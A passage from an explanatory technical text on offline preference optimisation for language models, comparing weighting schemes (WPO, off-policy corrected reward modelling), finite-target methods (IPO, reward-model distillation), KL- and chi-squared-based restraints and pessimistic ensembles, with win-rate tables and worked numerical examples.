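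The raw product is useless in practice. If one 200-token response has typical token probabilities of 0.5 and another has 0.25, the first is about $10^{60}$ times as probable, so a few pairs would take almost all the weight. Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) therefore averages over tokens and adjusts for how predictable the text is at each point:

$$w(x,y) = \left(\prod_{t} \frac{p_t(y_t)}{\sum_v p_t(v)^2}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

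Here $p_t(v)$ is the policy's probability for token $v$ at position $t$, given the prompt and the response so far. The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy. If the possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the denominator is 0.46, and the three tokens contribute factors of 1.30, 0.65 and 0.22. A response that the policy might have generated gets a weight near 1, even where several next tokens are plausible, while a response full of tokens much less probable than those the policy usually samples gets a much lower weight. Training multiplies the loss on each pair by both responses' weights, which it treats as constants. The forward pass already computes the necessary probabilities, so the weights add negligible computation.

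Zhou and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback and on a mixed dataset. The mixed dataset had five responses from the starting model and one from GPT-4 Turbo for each prompt, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, averaged over five runs:

| Data and method | Mistral-7B (SFT) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.5% | 26.0% |
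| UltraFeedback, DPO | 20.6% | 28.2% |
| UltraFeedback, WPO | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| Mixed data, DPO | 37.9% | 44.2% |
| Mixed data, WPO | 42.0% | 45.8% |

On UltraFeedback, weighting improved Mistral 22% as much as the mixed data did, and Llama 35% as much. But besides new responses from the policy, the mixed data also had the advantage of GPT-4 Turbo's responses and labels. The 76.7% win rate that Zhou and colleagues also report came from a newer model trained on mixed data, so it doesn't show what weighting can do for a fixed dataset.

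The adjustment for predictability mattered, since without it Mistral's win rate was 22.0%, only 1.4 points above DPO. Most of the benefit came from the rejected response's weight. Using only that weight worked about as well as using both, while using only the chosen response's weight was usually worse than ordinary DPO. This suggests that DPO wastes training on suppressing responses that the policy would rarely generate. However, generating new rejected responses added little in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

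*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that these weights do not truly correct for off-policy data. To make old responses stand in for new ones, the weight should be each response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. WPO leaves out the denominator, which is correct only if the original model gave every response the same probability. Developers often can't compute the denominator for a downloaded dataset such as UltraFeedback.

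The paper's own method uses the full ratio, but applies it to a reward model. It periodically retrains the reward model on the original pairs, giving more weight to those the current policy is more likely to generate, and then continues reinforcement learning with it. This requires no new labels, and it beat DPO, WPO and standard RLHF on summarisation and chat. However, the policy still has to generate text. The paper's error bound also grows with the largest weight, so the correction becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the data.

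No weighting scheme can provide evidence about responses missing from the dataset. In the earlier three-response example, policy Q writes the unjudged response C 91% of the time. The raw weight of the only pair, A against B, is 0.08 for policy P but 0.0008 for Q. The pair therefore loses influence as a policy drifts towards C, and nothing corrects the drift. Weighting also does not target spurious features. A policy that has learned to use bullet points assigns a higher probability to responses that contain them, so those responses get more weight.

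### Giving each pair a finite target

IPO's fixed target stops the reward margin from growing without limit. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on Mistral, IPO scored 25.0% and DPO scored 20.6%. Adding WPO's weights to IPO raised its score to 29.4%, the best result for that model on UltraFeedback, so the two methods seem to help with different problems.

IPO's target is the same for an obvious win and a narrow one. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, instead take a separate target for each pair from an explicit reward model $\hat r$. The policy learns to reproduce the reward model's differences:

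$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2) - \beta\,(h_1 - h_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two log-ratios. If the reward model estimates that 80% of judges would prefer the first response, the target margin is 1.39, even if the only recorded verdict went the other way. Regularising the reward model keeps these targets moderate.

Distillation adds the step of training a reward model, but the developer scores each response only once, before policy training begins. The reward model and the policy can have different sizes. The loss needs no preference labels, so the developer can add unlabelled responses from any source to improve coverage. Fisch and colleagues prove that, with sufficiently diverse responses, distillation has the same solution as RLHF with that reward model.

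A reward model trained on the old pairs can learn their spurious features too. Fisch and colleagues therefore also distil from a family of reward models that fit the data plausibly well, and maximise the policy's improvement under whichever model rates that improvement lowest. If one reward model scores long answers higher and another doesn't, merely writing longer answers no longer counts as an improvement. This "pessimistic" version amounts to adding a KL term to the distillation loss. Distillation did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on deliberately biased data, especially in the pessimistic version. But the family must include at least one reward model without the bias, and a developer who doesn't know what the bias is can't easily check that.

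### Restraining the policy on responses outside the data

A finite margin still does not determine how much probability the model gives to responses that no judge has seen. In the three-response example, IPO fixes the ratio between A and B but not the probability of C.

HyPO, from Song and colleagues' work on coverage, adds a KL penalty measured on the policy's own samples. These samples need no labels, so the method suits a developer who has computing power but no judge. Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), which Huang, Zhan and colleagues proposed in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), needs neither new labels nor samples from the policy. DPO computes its margin from $\log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. χPO replaces $\log z$ with $z + \log z$.

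The change makes large moves away from the reference much more expensive. At β = 0.1, suppose that one response's reward is 1 higher than that of another response whose probability stays the same as under the reference. DPO would multiply the better response's probability by about 22,000, but χPO would multiply it by only about 9. Both methods also distinguish the two policies that DPO can't tell apart:

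| | Probability of A, B, C | DPO loss | DPO loss plus 0.1 × KL divergence | χPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.595 | 0.629 | 0.520 |
| Policy Q | 0.08, 0.01, 0.91 | 0.595 | 0.716 | 0.587 |

χPO's guarantee depends on how well the data covers the policy that one hopes to match, instead of on how well it covers every possible policy. The proof assumes that the reference policy wrote the responses, that rewards are bounded and that the policy can express the solution. A downloaded dataset violates the first assumption. The new loss doesn't remove the problem of single verdicts either. As B's probability approaches zero, the loss on the pair still approaches zero, however improbable A is.

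*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Viano and colleagues) drops the assumption about who wrote the responses. Its method trains several policies on separate parts of the dataset and combines them pessimistically, favouring responses on which they agree. If three policies give an unseen response probabilities of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.02, the lowest value limits the influence of the highest. The guarantee again requires the data to cover only the policy to be matched, but it applies to tabular policies, in which training can adjust each probability separately. With language models, the policies share a starting point and may make the same mistakes, and training several of them takes more compute.

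DPO-COV, from Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), uses a single loss to protect against corrupted labels, over-optimisation and excessive length. Its error bound shrinks with more data as fast as the best known bounds for clean labels and no length penalty. The bound measures quality after subtracting the length penalty, so its usefulness is limited by how well the developer chooses that penalty. It gives no guarantee against spurious features other than length.

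### How the repairs compare with fresh data

The repairs that target spurious features have had less realistic tests than the ones that target stale pairs:

| Repair | Preference data in the language-model tests | Largest model | Must the developer know the spurious feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie training | Synthetic hotels | 1 billion parameters | Yes, in these tests |
| Selective tie learning | Synthetic hotels, and real safety data with planted emojis | 4 billion, in one run | Yes |
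| Length-regularised DPO | Anthropic's data and TL;DR | 2.8 billion | Yes |
| WPO | UltraFeedback | 8 billion | No, but it does not target spurious features |

Nobody has yet compared ties or a length penalty with freshly judged pairs on the same prompts, so we can't tell whether 500 well-chosen ties would help more than 500 new judgements.

Zhou and colleagues compared old and new data, using WPO for both. With Mistral, UltraFeedback gave slightly better results than the policy's own responses. Sun and colleagues trained the same SFT model, under the name Zephyr, with ordinary DPO, and it also did better on old pairs. The reason is probably that the model's own responses were poor, rather than that the weights had made the old pairs as useful as fresh ones. With Llama, whose own responses were better, fresh data gave better results even though the old pairs were weighted. A mixture of the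 policy's own responses and GPT-4 Turbo's gave the best results for both models.
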